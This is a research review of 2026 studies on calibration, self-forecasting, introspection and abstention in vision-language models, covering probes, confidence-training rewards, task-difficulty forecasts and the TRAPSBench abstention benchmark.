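Some developers show users a map of where a model directed its attention, and a sharp focus on one spot can look like a sign of a trustworthy answer. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same models, 3,090 questions and main figures, so the two papers are one study and don't independently confirm each other.

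The researchers measured how widely attention was spread over the image and how many separate areas it covered. Neither measure correlated noticeably with correctness (−0.012 and 0.001). Attention still mattered for answering, since hiding the 30% of patches that received the most attention reduced accuracy by 8 to 11 points in the two models they report. These results concern how concentrated attention is, not whether it falls on the right part of the image, so they don't conflict with CounterCount, in which models paid more attention to the altered parts when they answered correctly.

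They then compared several scores on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. The last row is for a linear probe they trained to predict from a model's activations whether the model's answer was right.

| Score (AUROC) | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Answer probability | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
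| Agreement among ten samples | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The probe did very well for two of the models, but it was trained on labelled examples of the same kind as the test questions. If a model's mistakes on POPE are mostly false "yes" answers, the probe could get part of its score by detecting that the model is about to answer "yes". As with the leg-counting probes, information that a researcher can extract may not be available to the model when it states its confidence.

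Answer probability did better on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs. For PaliGemma, it had an AUROC of 0.892 there, compared with 0.795 for the probe. The tables also contain at least one apparent error. In the second paper, each model's probe score on POPE is identical to its score on another benchmark, while the first paper gives PaliGemma 0.738 and 0.834.

Agreement among samples was a useful but imperfect sign of a correct answer on POPE for all three models. Mann and colleagues found that when all ten samples agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time.

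### Training separate confidence in seeing and reasoning

A user can't tell from a single confidence score whether the uncertainty lies in the model's reading of the image or in its reasoning. Xuan and colleagues asked models for their confidence in the visual part first, and report better calibration. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains models to separate visual confidence from reasoning confidence. The model describes the image, reasons from the description, and scores its confidence in each part from 0 to 10, which the researchers convert to a scale from 0 to 1.

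They combine the visual score v and the reasoning score r with the harmonic mean:

c = 2vr / (v + r)

The combined score c stays close to the lower of v and r. If v is 0.2 and r is 0.9, c is 0.33, while the ordinary average would be 0.55. A model that reasons confidently from a doubtful description should therefore have low overall confidence.

Training uses reinforcement learning with this reward:

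reward = correct − 2 × (c − correct)² − 0.4 × (v − s)²

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The middle term rewards confidence that matches the model's chance of being right. If that chance is p, the expected penalty is proportional to p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is smallest when c equals p. With an overall confidence of 0.9, the penalty is 1.62 for a wrong answer and 0.02 for a right one.

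The last term uses an estimate, s, of how reliable the description is, because the training data has no labels for this. Xiao and colleagues hide 80% of the image and measure how much this changes the model's predictions for the words of its description. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image. They combine this change with the model's certainty about each word, so s is high when both are high. With Gemini 3 Pro judging whether descriptions were correct, s had an AUROC of 0.746.

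Xiao and colleagues rescale s within each batch of training examples so that it averages around 0.5, whether most of the descriptions are true or false. The rescaled s can therefore teach the model which descriptions are more reliable than others, but not how many are right. The model has to learn the correct overall level of confidence from the middle term.

The table gives averages over 13 benchmarks. The rival method is the strongest alternative that Xiao and colleagues tried. For the smaller model, this was RLCR, which rewards accuracy and a single confidence figure.

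| Model | Measure | Before training | Strongest rival | VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Accuracy | 51.6% | 70.4% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | AUROC | 0.524 | 0.694 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | ECE | 0.421 | 0.167 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Accuracy | 61.0% | 73.1% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | AUROC | 0.553 | 0.670 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | ECE | 0.401 | 0.171 | 0.071 |

### Better self-knowledge or a lower average?

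An overconfident model can improve its ECE just by stating lower confidence in every answer. Ferdous rescaled his model's confidence to fit its accuracy on clear photographs, which reduced ECE on those photographs from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light. Such rescaling can't improve AUROC, because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence.

VL-Calibration improved AUROC, so it did more than shift average confidence. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the 13 separate results before training average 0.524, compared with 0.763 afterwards. One table in the paper also lists 0.763 as the figure before training, but this is probably a copying error, since it doesn't match the 13 results.

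The gain depended on the visual estimate. When Xiao and colleagues split the confidence into two scores without this estimate, AUROC was 0.682, slightly below RLCR's 0.694. Adding the estimate raised it to 0.751. A final change, which penalises the least certain words in the descriptions behind wrong answers more heavily, raised it to 0.763.

The visual score also seems to be a rough measure of visual correctness. The researchers labelled replies to 1,000 problems by hand as visually correct or incorrect. Before training, the model gave both groups high visual scores, but afterwards it gave clearly lower ones to the incorrect group. When they removed the images from one mathematics benchmark, the trained model's average confidence fell from 0.834 to 0.218, while the untrained model's fell from 0.926 to 0.698. With the images present, the trained model's confidence was still about 8 points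 higher than its accuracy.

The model's stated confidence now better predicts which of its answers are right, so its self-knowledge has improved in a practical sense. But these results don't show that it assesses each answer. It may have learned during training which kinds of question it usually gets wrong, and now state less confidence on all of them. Researchers could test this by sampling several answers to the same question and checking whether the right ones come with higher confidence than the wrong ones.

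### What the confident errors have in common

Xiao and colleagues also reviewed 1,000 replies by hand and sorted the wrong answers with overall confidence above 0.40 into three types. The most common was visual hallucination, in which the model described something that wasn't there or misread what was. The other two were reasoning bias, in which it took a flawed logical shortcut, and shortcut reliance, in which its prior knowledge overrode the evidence in the image.

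A cut-off of 0.40 is low for calling an answer confident, and the boundary between the first and third types is uncertain. A model that reports a fourth leg on a three-legged dog has hallucinated a leg, but probably did so because dogs usually have four. The reply alone doesn't show whether poor perception or a prior caused the mistake. To find out, researchers would have to retest the model with a changed image or question, as Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues did.

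## Predicting in advance which tasks will be hard

Confidence scores on individual answers come too late for some decisions. Someone choosing between a cheap VLM and a better one for a batch of blurred invoices needs to know beforehand how well the cheap one reads blurred text. Kim and Moon tested whether VLMs can predict how well they will do on a given kind of task. Most models overestimated their accuracy and misjudged which kinds of task are hard, even kinds that are hard for every model.

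### Asking for a forecast

Kim and Moon took 12,855 questions from 19 benchmarks and sorted them into 13 kinds of visual task, such as counting, text recognition and visual mathematics. They tested 27 open models with 2 to 31 billion parameters and six proprietary ones. The proprietary models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra from OpenAI, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google. They turned reasoning off, or down to its lowest level, where possible.

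Each model was given a short description of a kind of task and two examples, then made a forecast for 100 new questions. The researchers asked for each forecast in three different wordings and averaged the replies. They scored the forecasts for only 11 of the 13 kinds of task, because the other two didn't rank the models reliably. One open model often didn't follow the reply format, so most results cover only the other 26 models.

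On average, the 26 open models forecast a score of 84% and scored 72%, and 23 of them overestimated their scores. GLM-4.6V-Flash, chosen as a typical open model, forecast 80% for spatial relations and 82% for visual mathematics, but scored 88% and 52%. The strongest proprietary models underestimated their scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast 12 points less than it scored, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 forecast 18 points less.

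A model can predict its average score accurately and still make large errors in its predictions for individual tasks. GPT-6.1 Terra forecast an overall score of 86% and scored 87%, but its lowest forecast was for finding small details in large images, where it scored 94%.

### Which of two kinds is harder?

To test whether models know where they are weak, Kim and Moon compared seven of the task types in pairs. A model was right about a pair if it gave the lower forecast to the type on which it did worse. Pairs with a bigger gap in accuracy counted more.

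The open models' forecasts identified the harder of two kinds of task in 52% of cases, about as often as guessing would. Using the average accuracy of the other open models identified it in 94%, and no open model's forecasts did as well. When the researchers asked models directly which of two kinds they would do better on, only 42% of choices were correct. Two thirds of the replies named the kind listed first in the prompt. Because each pair appeared in both orders, this habit would pull the result towards 50%, not below it. A likelier reason is that the models expected to do 7 points better on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that mostly need perception, but did 10 points worse.

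The 94% is a demanding standard because it comes from other models' marked answers to the same questions. The model was given only two examples, which the researchers had picked from the shorter questions. One example of a "college-level" question asked only which letter in a picture represents oxygen. GLM-4.6V-Flash forecast a score of 88% on college-level questions and got 57%, an error that is easier to excuse if it treated the example as typical.

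The choice of examples mattered. With four other sets, the forecasts picked the harder kind in 58 to 68% of cases, so 52% is at the low end of what these models can do. But even 68% is far below 94%, and the overestimation was as large as before.

Models may also fail to apply some of what they know. When asked how "a typical vision-language model" would do, they picked the kind of task that was harder for themselves in 59% of cases, compared with 52% when asked directly about themselves. Only Claude Haiku 5.5 clearly succeeded with the indirect prompt. Its forecasts were right in 85% of cases, compared with 70% for the other models' average, but in only 49% when it was asked directly about itself.

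The models also mispredicted how the number of objects and image quality affect their accuracy. Accuracy at counting falls as the number of objects rises, but 22 of the 27 open models forecast nearly the same accuracy for 21–50 objects as for 1–3. For blurred or partly covered images, most forecast too large a drop, often to 0%. Some of these forecasts may be sensible estimates of how much the model could still see, but they were too low as forecasts of a score because many questions were multiple choice, and a model that sees nothing still guesses some correctly.

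### Separating shared difficulty from a model's own weaknesses

The same tasks are mostly hard for all the models. Kim and Moon attribute 44% of the variation in the open models' scores to how hard each kind of task is and 36% to how good each model is overall. The remaining 20% comes from models doing unusually well or badly on particular kinds of task, and little of it is due to chance. A model could therefore forecast its own scores quite well using only information about which tasks are hard for VLMs in general.

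To find out whether forecasts contain anything more, the researchers calculated a partial correlation for each model:

1. For each kind of task, they took the average accuracy of the other open models as a reference, R.
2. Across the 11 kinds, they fitted a straight line that estimates the model's accuracy from R. The difference between actual and estimated accuracy, called the residual, shows where the model is stronger or weaker than the others would suggest.
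3. They fitted a second line that estimates the model's forecasts from R, and took those residuals too.
4. They correlated the two sets of residuals.

accuracy = a + b × R + e

forecast = a′ + b′ × R + d

partial correlation = correlation between d and e

A model that forecasts 80% for everything scores zero, and so does one whose forecasts only follow what is hard for all models. A positive score means that the model raises its forecasts where it is unusually strong and lowers them where it is unusually weak. These are some of the figures for GLM-4.6V-Flash:

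| Kind of task | Reference | Accuracy | Accuracy residual | Forecast | Forecast residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small details in large images | 66% | 76% | +8 | 82% | −4 |
| Text recognition | 72% | 81% | +6 | 98% | +13 |
| Counting | 71% | 77% | +3 | 87% | +1 |
| Spatial relations | 86% | 88% | −4 | 80% | −3 |
| Visual mathematics | 57% | 52% | −5 | 82% | −6 |

For visual mathematics, the first line predicts a score of 57%, and the model scored 52%, a residual of −5. The model's own forecast was also lower than the second line predicts, which counts as a little self-knowledge. The model was strongest on small details, but its forecast for them was too low.

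GLM-4.6V-Flash scored +0.33 across the 11 kinds. Nearly all of that comes from text recognition, since the other ten kinds roughly cancel each other out. With so few kinds, one lucky forecast can produce a decent score, so the average over many models is more informative.

That average was +0.12 for the 26 open models, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to +0.28. Some of it may come from three Mistral models that often forecast 0%, in many cases adding that they couldn't process images. Without them, the average was +0.06. When Kim and Moon replaced each model's forecasts with those that other models had made about themselves, the score was −0.01. The models' own forecasts did slightly better, but not by enough to rule out chance.

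### What a few answers reveal

Some of the information that forecasts lack appears once a model answers questions. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind without telling it whether its answers were right. They then used the model's average answer probability for each kind in place of its forecast.

| Signal | Partial correlation, open models |
|---|---|
| Forecast before answering | +0.12 |
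| Confidence stated after each answer | +0.13 |
| Answer probability, five questions per kind | +0.26 |
| Answer probability, all questions | +0.36 |
| Other models' answer probability | −0.01 |

With five questions, the score was above zero for 23 of the 26 open models. Other models' probabilities on the same questions didn't show this signal, so it reflects more than which questions are hard.

The comparison with forecasts is somewhat unfair, because the model has five attempts to draw on. Even so, answer probability beat the forecast for only 17 of the 26 models. Confidence stated after each answer is the fairer comparison, and it did no better than the forecasts. This fits the earlier finding that answer probability usually ranks single answers better than verbalised confidence does.

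Two of the proprietary models provide token probabilities. With five questions per kind, answer probability scored +0.46 for GPT-6 Luna and +0.16 for GPT-6.1 Terra, while the models' own forecasts scored −0.03 and −0.45. Answer probability may be a weaker signal in models that reason before answering, since Welch and colleagues found that reasoning makes it a worse guide to correctness. Kim and Moon reran their forecasting tests on two models with reasoning on, but report no answer-probability results for them.

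### Can training teach a model its weaknesses?

Seeing its earlier answers marked right or wrong helps a model forecast how well it will do, mainly because the marks show how often it was right. When Kim and Moon added 15 marked answers to the prompt, the average error of the forecasts fell from 22 to 12 points. Unmarked answers reduced it only to 19. When Kim and Moon presented another model's record as the model's own, every forecast moved towards that record.

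A record covers only the kind of task it comes from. The researchers trained three models to predict their own accuracy, to see whether models could learn to anticipate weaknesses on new kinds of task. They split the tasks into 31 narrower kinds, added 109 image conditions, and tested each model only on kinds left out of its training. For comparison, they also trained each model in the same way to predict the accuracy of another model with different strengths.

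| Model | Trained on the accuracy of | Forecast minus accuracy | Correct direct choices | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | (untrained) | +15.6 points | 48% | +0.08 |
| | itself | +2.3 | 53% | −0.49 |
| | GLM-4.6V-Flash | −7.5 | 61% | −0.31 |
| Gemma-4-31B | (untrained) | +12.8 | 57% | +0.12 |
| | itself | −0.9 | 48% | −0.11 |
| | GLM-4.6V-Flash | −9.1 | 63% | −0.11 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | (untrained) | +14.8 | 50% | −0.01 |
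| | itself | +0.2 | 68% | +0.36 |
| | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | +7.6 | 52% | +0.40 |

Training each model on its own accuracy nearly removed its overestimation, even for new kinds of task. But a model trained on a weaker model's accuracy started to underestimate itself, so it had learned the accuracy level in its training data, whether or not that level matched its own.

The models still couldn't reliably predict which of two new kinds of task they would do better on, while choosing the kind with the higher average accuracy among other models was right in 94 to 96% of cases. GLM-4.6V-Flash improved most, from 50% to 68%. Its partial correlation also rose, but it rose just as much when the model learned from another model's accuracy, so the gain can't have come from information about the model itself.

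These results don't show that such training is impossible. Each model learned from at most 25 kinds of task, and Kim and Moon note that methods other than supervised training might work better. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) found that, in text-only tests on single questions, reinforcement learning gave the best balance between teaching a model to judge its own ability and preserving that ability.

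More training data may not be enough, however. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) trained ten text models on up to 100,000 factual questions to predict their own accuracy. On questions similar to the training data, their predictions tracked their accuracy. On other topics, the predictions mostly tracked consistency, which is how strongly a model favours one answer, right or wrong. One model trained on medical questions predicted high accuracy on many questions that it reliably got wrong. A visual equivalent would be a model that always reports four legs on a dog, even when the image shows a different number.

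### Handing off tasks and choosing smaller images

Kim and Moon also tested whether forecasts are good enough to guide two decisions. In the first, a model hands off whole kinds of task to a stronger system, starting with the kind it gave the lowest forecast. Each of the 11 kinds had 50 questions, and every question handed off counted as correct. The best order of handing off the kinds scores 1, a random order scores 0 on average, and the worst order scores −1.

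In the second decision, a model saves resources by choosing the lowest-quality image that keeps its loss of accuracy within a limit set by the user. Image quality fell in steps, through lower resolution or heavier compression, and the score is the number of steps between the model's choice and the best one. The researchers trained the models separately for this decision, on how much their accuracy drops.

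| Basis for the decision | Handing off (higher is better) | Image choice (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of the open models | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| Three models before training | 0.10 | 1.7 |
| The same three, trained on their own results | 0.59 | 1.0 |
| The same three, trained on another model's results | 0.49 | 1.2 |
| Other models' average results | 0.84 | 0.7–0.8 |

Untrained models handed off tasks almost at random. Training helped, which seems to conflict with the finding that it didn't teach models which kinds of task are hard. One reason is that the other test asked a model to compare two kinds of task directly, while handing off used the order of its separate forecasts, which training improved more. Another reason is that much of the improvement came from learning which tasks are hard for models in general, since training on another model's results helped nearly as much as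 training on the model's own.

Results also varied widely around the averages. Training GLM-4.6V-Flash on its own results raised its score at handing off from −0.48 to 0.74, but training Gemma-4-31B on its own results raised its score only from 0.16 to 0.29. Gemma reached 0.70 after training on the other model's results.

Answer probability did poorly here, although it had revealed the most about particular weaknesses. Handing off in order of answer probability scored 0.11 with five questions per kind and 0.22 with all of them. The order depends mostly on difficulty that models share, so a signal can reveal something about a model's own weaknesses and still predict the order poorly. For deciding what to hand off, other models' published scores on similar tasks are currently more useful than any of the model's self-reports.

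### What would count as introspection?

Researchers disagree about how much a model must know about itself before the word "introspection" applies. The experiments in this debate used only text.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that can't be derived from training data alone. In the paper's test, a model must predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" could be an introspective report if the model had never received feedback on its multiplication.

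Researchers asked models to predict properties of their own answers, such as whether the next number they wrote in a series would be even. After training on examples of its own behaviour, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly in 48.5% of cases, while GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, predicted Llama correctly in 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly in 49.4% of cases, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly in 36.6%. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training. Its predictions matched its new behaviour more often (35.4%) than its old behaviour (21.7%), although it had seen no examples of predictions about the new behaviour.

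The ability was narrow, and before training the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The models couldn't predict features of long replies, and Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) adds that a model may predict itself better than a second model does without introspecting, because the two differ in training or design. Binder and colleagues had the models in each pair predict each other, which rules out a simple difference in ability but perhaps not every difference in training or design.

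They suggest that models work out the answer they would give and then report a property of it. A model could find out this way that its next number would be even, but not that its answer would be correct, and it can't work through 100 questions it hasn't seen. Their positive result is therefore compatible with VLMs' poor forecasts.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose that a model introspects only if its method of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They were responding to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which counts an accurate self-report as introspection if the internal state helped to cause it. Song and colleagues object that, by that definition, a person who reads their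 own temperature off a thermometer would be introspecting.

Song and colleagues tested whether models can judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always said "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. Song and colleagues accept the results in *Looking Inward* as evidence of privileged access in larger models after training.

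*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that even privileged access isn't enough for introspection, because a model could predict its own answer just by computing it, without representing anything about its own state. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claims that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour, though the ability doesn't transfer easily between models or tasks.

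The VLM forecasts don't meet the stricter criterion because they had no reliable advantage over forecasts that other models had made about themselves. Answer probability is a less clear case. It reveals weaknesses particular to the model, but anyone who can see the token probabilities can calculate it just as easily. Kim and Moon trained Qwen3.5-9B to state its accuracy after seeing five of its own ungraded answers. Another model trained to estimate Qwen's accuracy from the same answers did about as well, so Qwen had no clear privileged access in this case either.

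### Shared difficulty in text-only models

Models also tend to track general difficulty instead of their own ability on text tasks. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 language models whether they could answer questions from six text benchmarks. The models mostly agreed about which factual questions were hard, but differed in how readily they said they could answer them.

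They then looked at questions where two models made opposite predictions about whether they could answer, and checked whether the model that predicted success did better. For general-knowledge questions, the average relationship was 0.037 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Even this weak relationship disappeared when they compared models of similar accuracy.

Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but models trained to reason had often solved the problem before saying whether they could. Their replies are still useful, but they reflect what the models learned by trying rather than what they knew beforehand. The single yes-or-no replies may also have hidden small differences in confidence.

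In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer correctly. Overall, probes on another model's activations worked about as well. But on factual questions that only one of the two models got right, probes on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, which agreement between the models had hidden in the overall results. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

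So text models may carry a little information about their own knowledge before they answer, even if they don't report it. Kim and Moon looked for a similar signal in three VLMs and found none that was specific to a model's own activations, but their probes were trained on few kinds of task.

### Misjudging difficulty itself

These results make it harder to choose between task difficulty and poor self-knowledge as explanations of failure. The 30-point error in GLM-4.6V-Flash's forecast for visual mathematics shows why. Its size can be worked out from the model's averages and the fitted line:

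| Part of the error | Points |
|---|---|
| The model overestimates itself on all tasks | +10 |
| Visual mathematics is harder than average for every model | +18 |
| The model is unusually weak at visual mathematics | +5 |
| The model lowered its forecast for this kind of task | −3 |
| **Total** | **30** |

Only 5 of the 30 points concern a weakness particular to this model. The largest part comes from misjudging the task, which the model could have avoided with general knowledge of what VLMs find hard. A bad forecast is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge of its own limits.

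Which tasks are hard for a model also depends on whether its reasoning is turned on. Turning it on raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on visual mathematics from 78% to 90%. The other models' average results, measured with reasoning off, then correctly predicted which of two kinds of task was harder for Qwen in only 51% of cases, down from 85%. Qwen's own forecasts were correct in 56% of cases, up from 21%. Results from models with reasoning off could therefore mislead a user about which tasks will be hard for a model with reasoning on.

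*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that in text-only tests every model overestimated its chances of completing tasks, but most predicted better than chance which ones they would complete. The models chose which tasks to attempt roughly rationally given their estimated chances of success, so their bad decisions came from inaccurate estimates.

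If VLMs decide how carefully to look or how long to reason based on how hard a question seems, misjudging difficulty could cause wrong answers. For example, o3 often answered questions about altered pictures without reasoning first, perhaps because counting a dog's legs looks easy. Researchers could test this by asking models to predict how hard each question will be before they answer it, then checking whether they reason least, and fail most, on hard questions they expected to be easy.

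## Recognising that the image does not contain the answer

If a wall hides the end of a race, a model should decline to name the winner. A model that guesses with 50% confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but researchers judge abstention by whether the image contains the answer. By that standard, a lucky guess is a failure, and so is declining a hard question whose answer is clearly visible.

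### Matched pairs of physics videos

To score abstention, researchers must know for certain which questions the evidence can answer. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) therefore used a physics simulator to make 1,404 pairs of test items. The video provides enough information to answer only one item in each pair.

| Kind of pair | Number | What makes the second item unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
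| Occlusion | 202 | A wall hides the outcome |
| Chaotic motion | 500 | The video stops before the outcome, which tiny differences could change |
| Ill-posed question, occlusion scenes | 202 | The full video plays, but the question is about a detail it can't show |
| Ill-posed question, chaotic scenes | 500 | The full video plays, but the question has a false premise |

In one chaotic scene, a ball drops onto a seesaw, and the question is whether it ended up in the left bin, the right bin or somewhere else. An ill-posed question about the same scene is "What is the weight of the red color?"

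They tested 16 models, including versions of Gemini, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL, with three prompts. The standard prompt didn't mention abstention. The second added only a structured format, with separate fields for reasoning and answer. The third, called "guided", told the model to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence was insufficient. Three language models then judged from the text of each reply whether the tested model had abstained.

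### Scoring both kinds of mistake

The score rewards a model only if it answers correctly when it can and abstains when it can't:

score = accuracy × max(0, correct abstention rate − false abstention rate)

Accuracy is the share of answerable questions that the model gets right. The correct abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions it declines, and the false abstention rate is the share of answerable ones it declines.

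A model that always abstains scores 0, because its accuracy is 0 and both its abstention rates are 100%. A model that never abstains also scores 0, even if it gets every answerable question right, because both its abstention rates are 0%.

With the standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 53.3% of the answerable chaotic questions right. It declined to answer 42.7% of the unanswerable ones and 1.0% of the answerable ones, so its score was 0.533 × (0.427 − 0.010), or 0.222. Its scores on the other three sets were 0.306, 0.293 and 0.347. The published total, 0.292, is the average of the four scores. Multiplying the model's average accuracy by the difference between its average refusal rates gives about 0.30, so readers can't reproduce the totals from the published averages.

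The score also depends on how accurate a model is on the physics. Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, declined 43% of the unanswerable questions, more than any other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it came eighth because it got only 47% of the answerable ones right.

### Telling models to say "I don't know"

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with the standard prompt, at 0.292. The structured format had mixed effects, but the guided prompt raised every model's score. The table shows scores for seven of the models, first with the standard prompt and then with the guided one.

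| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% | 0.292 → 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% | 0.199 → 0.564 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 38% → 66% | 1.4% → 2.8% | 0.246 → 0.441 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28% → 39% | 1.1% → 8.9% | 0.142 → 0.155 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% | 0.126 → 0.447 |
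| GPT-5-mini | 3% → 34% | 0.1% → 0.9% | 0.018 → 0.224 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% | 0.160 → 0.215 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro declined many more unanswerable questions but few more answerable ones, so it could mostly tell the two apart. Gemma was less selective. On the occlusion pairs, it declined 58% of the unanswerable questions but also 36% of the answerable ones.

The standard prompt tells the model that its output controls a robot in real time, and ends with an instruction to "provide your final answer", which a model could reasonably take as a request for its best guess. The judges also had to count "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer, so a model that guesses and admits its doubt gets no credit. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) notes that other tests of abstention also treat it as all or nothing.

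### Impossible questions and missing evidence

Models declined ill-posed questions more often than questions whose visual evidence was missing. In the chaotic scenes, Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct declined 82% of the ill-posed questions but only 13% of the questions about videos that stopped early. Across all models and scenes, the typical ratio between the two rates was about four to one. An ill-posed question, such as one about the weight of a colour, makes no sense whatever the video shows, but a video that stops early can look normal.

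The size of this gap is uncertain. Pramono and colleagues measured it before a review of their benchmark in which they discarded 24 of the 226 occlusion pairs, corrected 22 and reworded the chaotic questions. Before the review, GPT-5 with medium reasoning declined 0.1% of the questions about shortened videos and 14.6% of the ill-posed ones, a ratio they give as 197 to one. In the new test, it declined 6.1% of the questions about shortened videos. They didn't repeat the ill-posed chaotic questions, but if the model still declined 14.6% of them, the ratio would be about 2.4 to one. On the corrected occlusion scenes, 14 of the 16 models still declined ill-posed questions more often than questions about hidden outcomes.

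Models were also more likely to decline to answer when the gap in the evidence was obvious. In the original test, they declined 41% of the time when two balls raced through a tunnel, but never when asked whether a block slid off its support. The guided prompt raised the rate for the block question to only 3.8%. Pramono and colleagues suggest that models have strong expectations about such events and fill in the missing answer from general knowledge of the world.

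### Mixed effects of reasoning

Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct abstention rate by 4 to 13 points, depending on the set. Lowering Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning budget left its score almost unchanged. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL 235B declined fewer unanswerable questions than the instruct version (29% versus 38%), but the two versions also differ in training.

The researchers examined about 100 failures from each of six models and found that 87 to 99% contained invented observations. In one case, a wall hid an object's entire movement, but Gemini 2.5 Pro described the object hitting another wall at 3.2 seconds and bouncing back.

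The thinking version of Qwen expressed doubt while reasoning in 24% of its failures, compared with 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pramono and colleagues conclude that Qwen overrides its own doubt. That describes these failures, but the sample includes no successful abstentions, so it can't show how often doubt leads a model to abstain.

### A signal inside the models

Pramono and colleagues argue that models distinguish answerable from unanswerable items internally but don't express the difference. They first trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen3-VL 8B. Probes trained and tested on the same set scored perfectly from the first layer, but this is weak evidence for their claim, because a video with a wall in front of the action looks different from one without.

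They therefore tested each probe on a different set. One probe, trained to separate hidden outcomes from visible ones, separated ill-posed questions from ordinary ones in chaotic scenes with an AUROC of 0.91. Paired examples differ only in the video in the first set and only in the question in the second, so the probe can't have succeeded just by detecting a wall. The other 11 combinations ranged from 0.57 to 0.88. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the test results to choose the best layer for each combination.

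The probes did about as well when the researchers kept only the unanswerable items on which the model had failed to abstain, so they were detecting more than whether the model was about to say "I don't know". Probes on Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B gave broadly similar results.

For the steering test, the researchers computed the average difference between activations for unanswerable and answerable items in one set. In another set, they added this difference to the activations for answerable items and subtracted it from the activations for unanswerable items. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL 8B abstained before and after steering.

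| Prompt | Answerable items, direction added | Unanswerable items, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% → 1% | 10% → 4% |
| Guided | 11% → 54% | 67% → 32% |

Steering changed how often the model abstained, but with the standard prompt it could hardly make the model abstain more. Pramono and colleagues compare the prompt to a gate that blocks the signal. Not all models show this effect. With the same prompt, adding the direction raised abstention from 3% to 17% in Gemma and from 13% to 50% in LLaVA.

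The effect also depended on which scenes the directions came from. With the guided prompt, directions from the occlusion scenes raised Qwen's abstention rate on answerable items to 75%, while those from the chaotic scenes raised it only to 15%.

### Is expression the bottleneck?

Pramono and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is expression, not perception. But a probe can detect a cue that the model doesn't treat as a reason to abstain. For example, the activations might encode that nothing in the video matches what the question is about. The probe learns from the researchers' labels that this pattern means "unanswerable", but the model may never have learned that connection. If so, the model fails to abstain because it hasn't concluded that the question is unanswerable, rather than because it fails to express that conclusion.

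Steering doesn't settle this, because it made the model decline questions that it could have answered. Steering with a direction for hedging in general would have the same effect. Pramono and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely because the direction works across different kinds of missing evidence. They could test it by adding the same direction to both items in each pair. If the direction represents missing evidence, abstention should rise more on the unanswerable item than on the answerable one.

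The effect of the guided prompt is also ambiguous. The prompt may change which replies the model treats as acceptable, so that it declines where it would have given its best guess. Or it may cause the model to check whether the evidence is there when it otherwise would not have. Neither explanation requires the model to have been suppressing a judgement it had already made. The invented observations do count against the idea that models were only giving a best guess, because a model can guess an answer without inventing a collision to support it.

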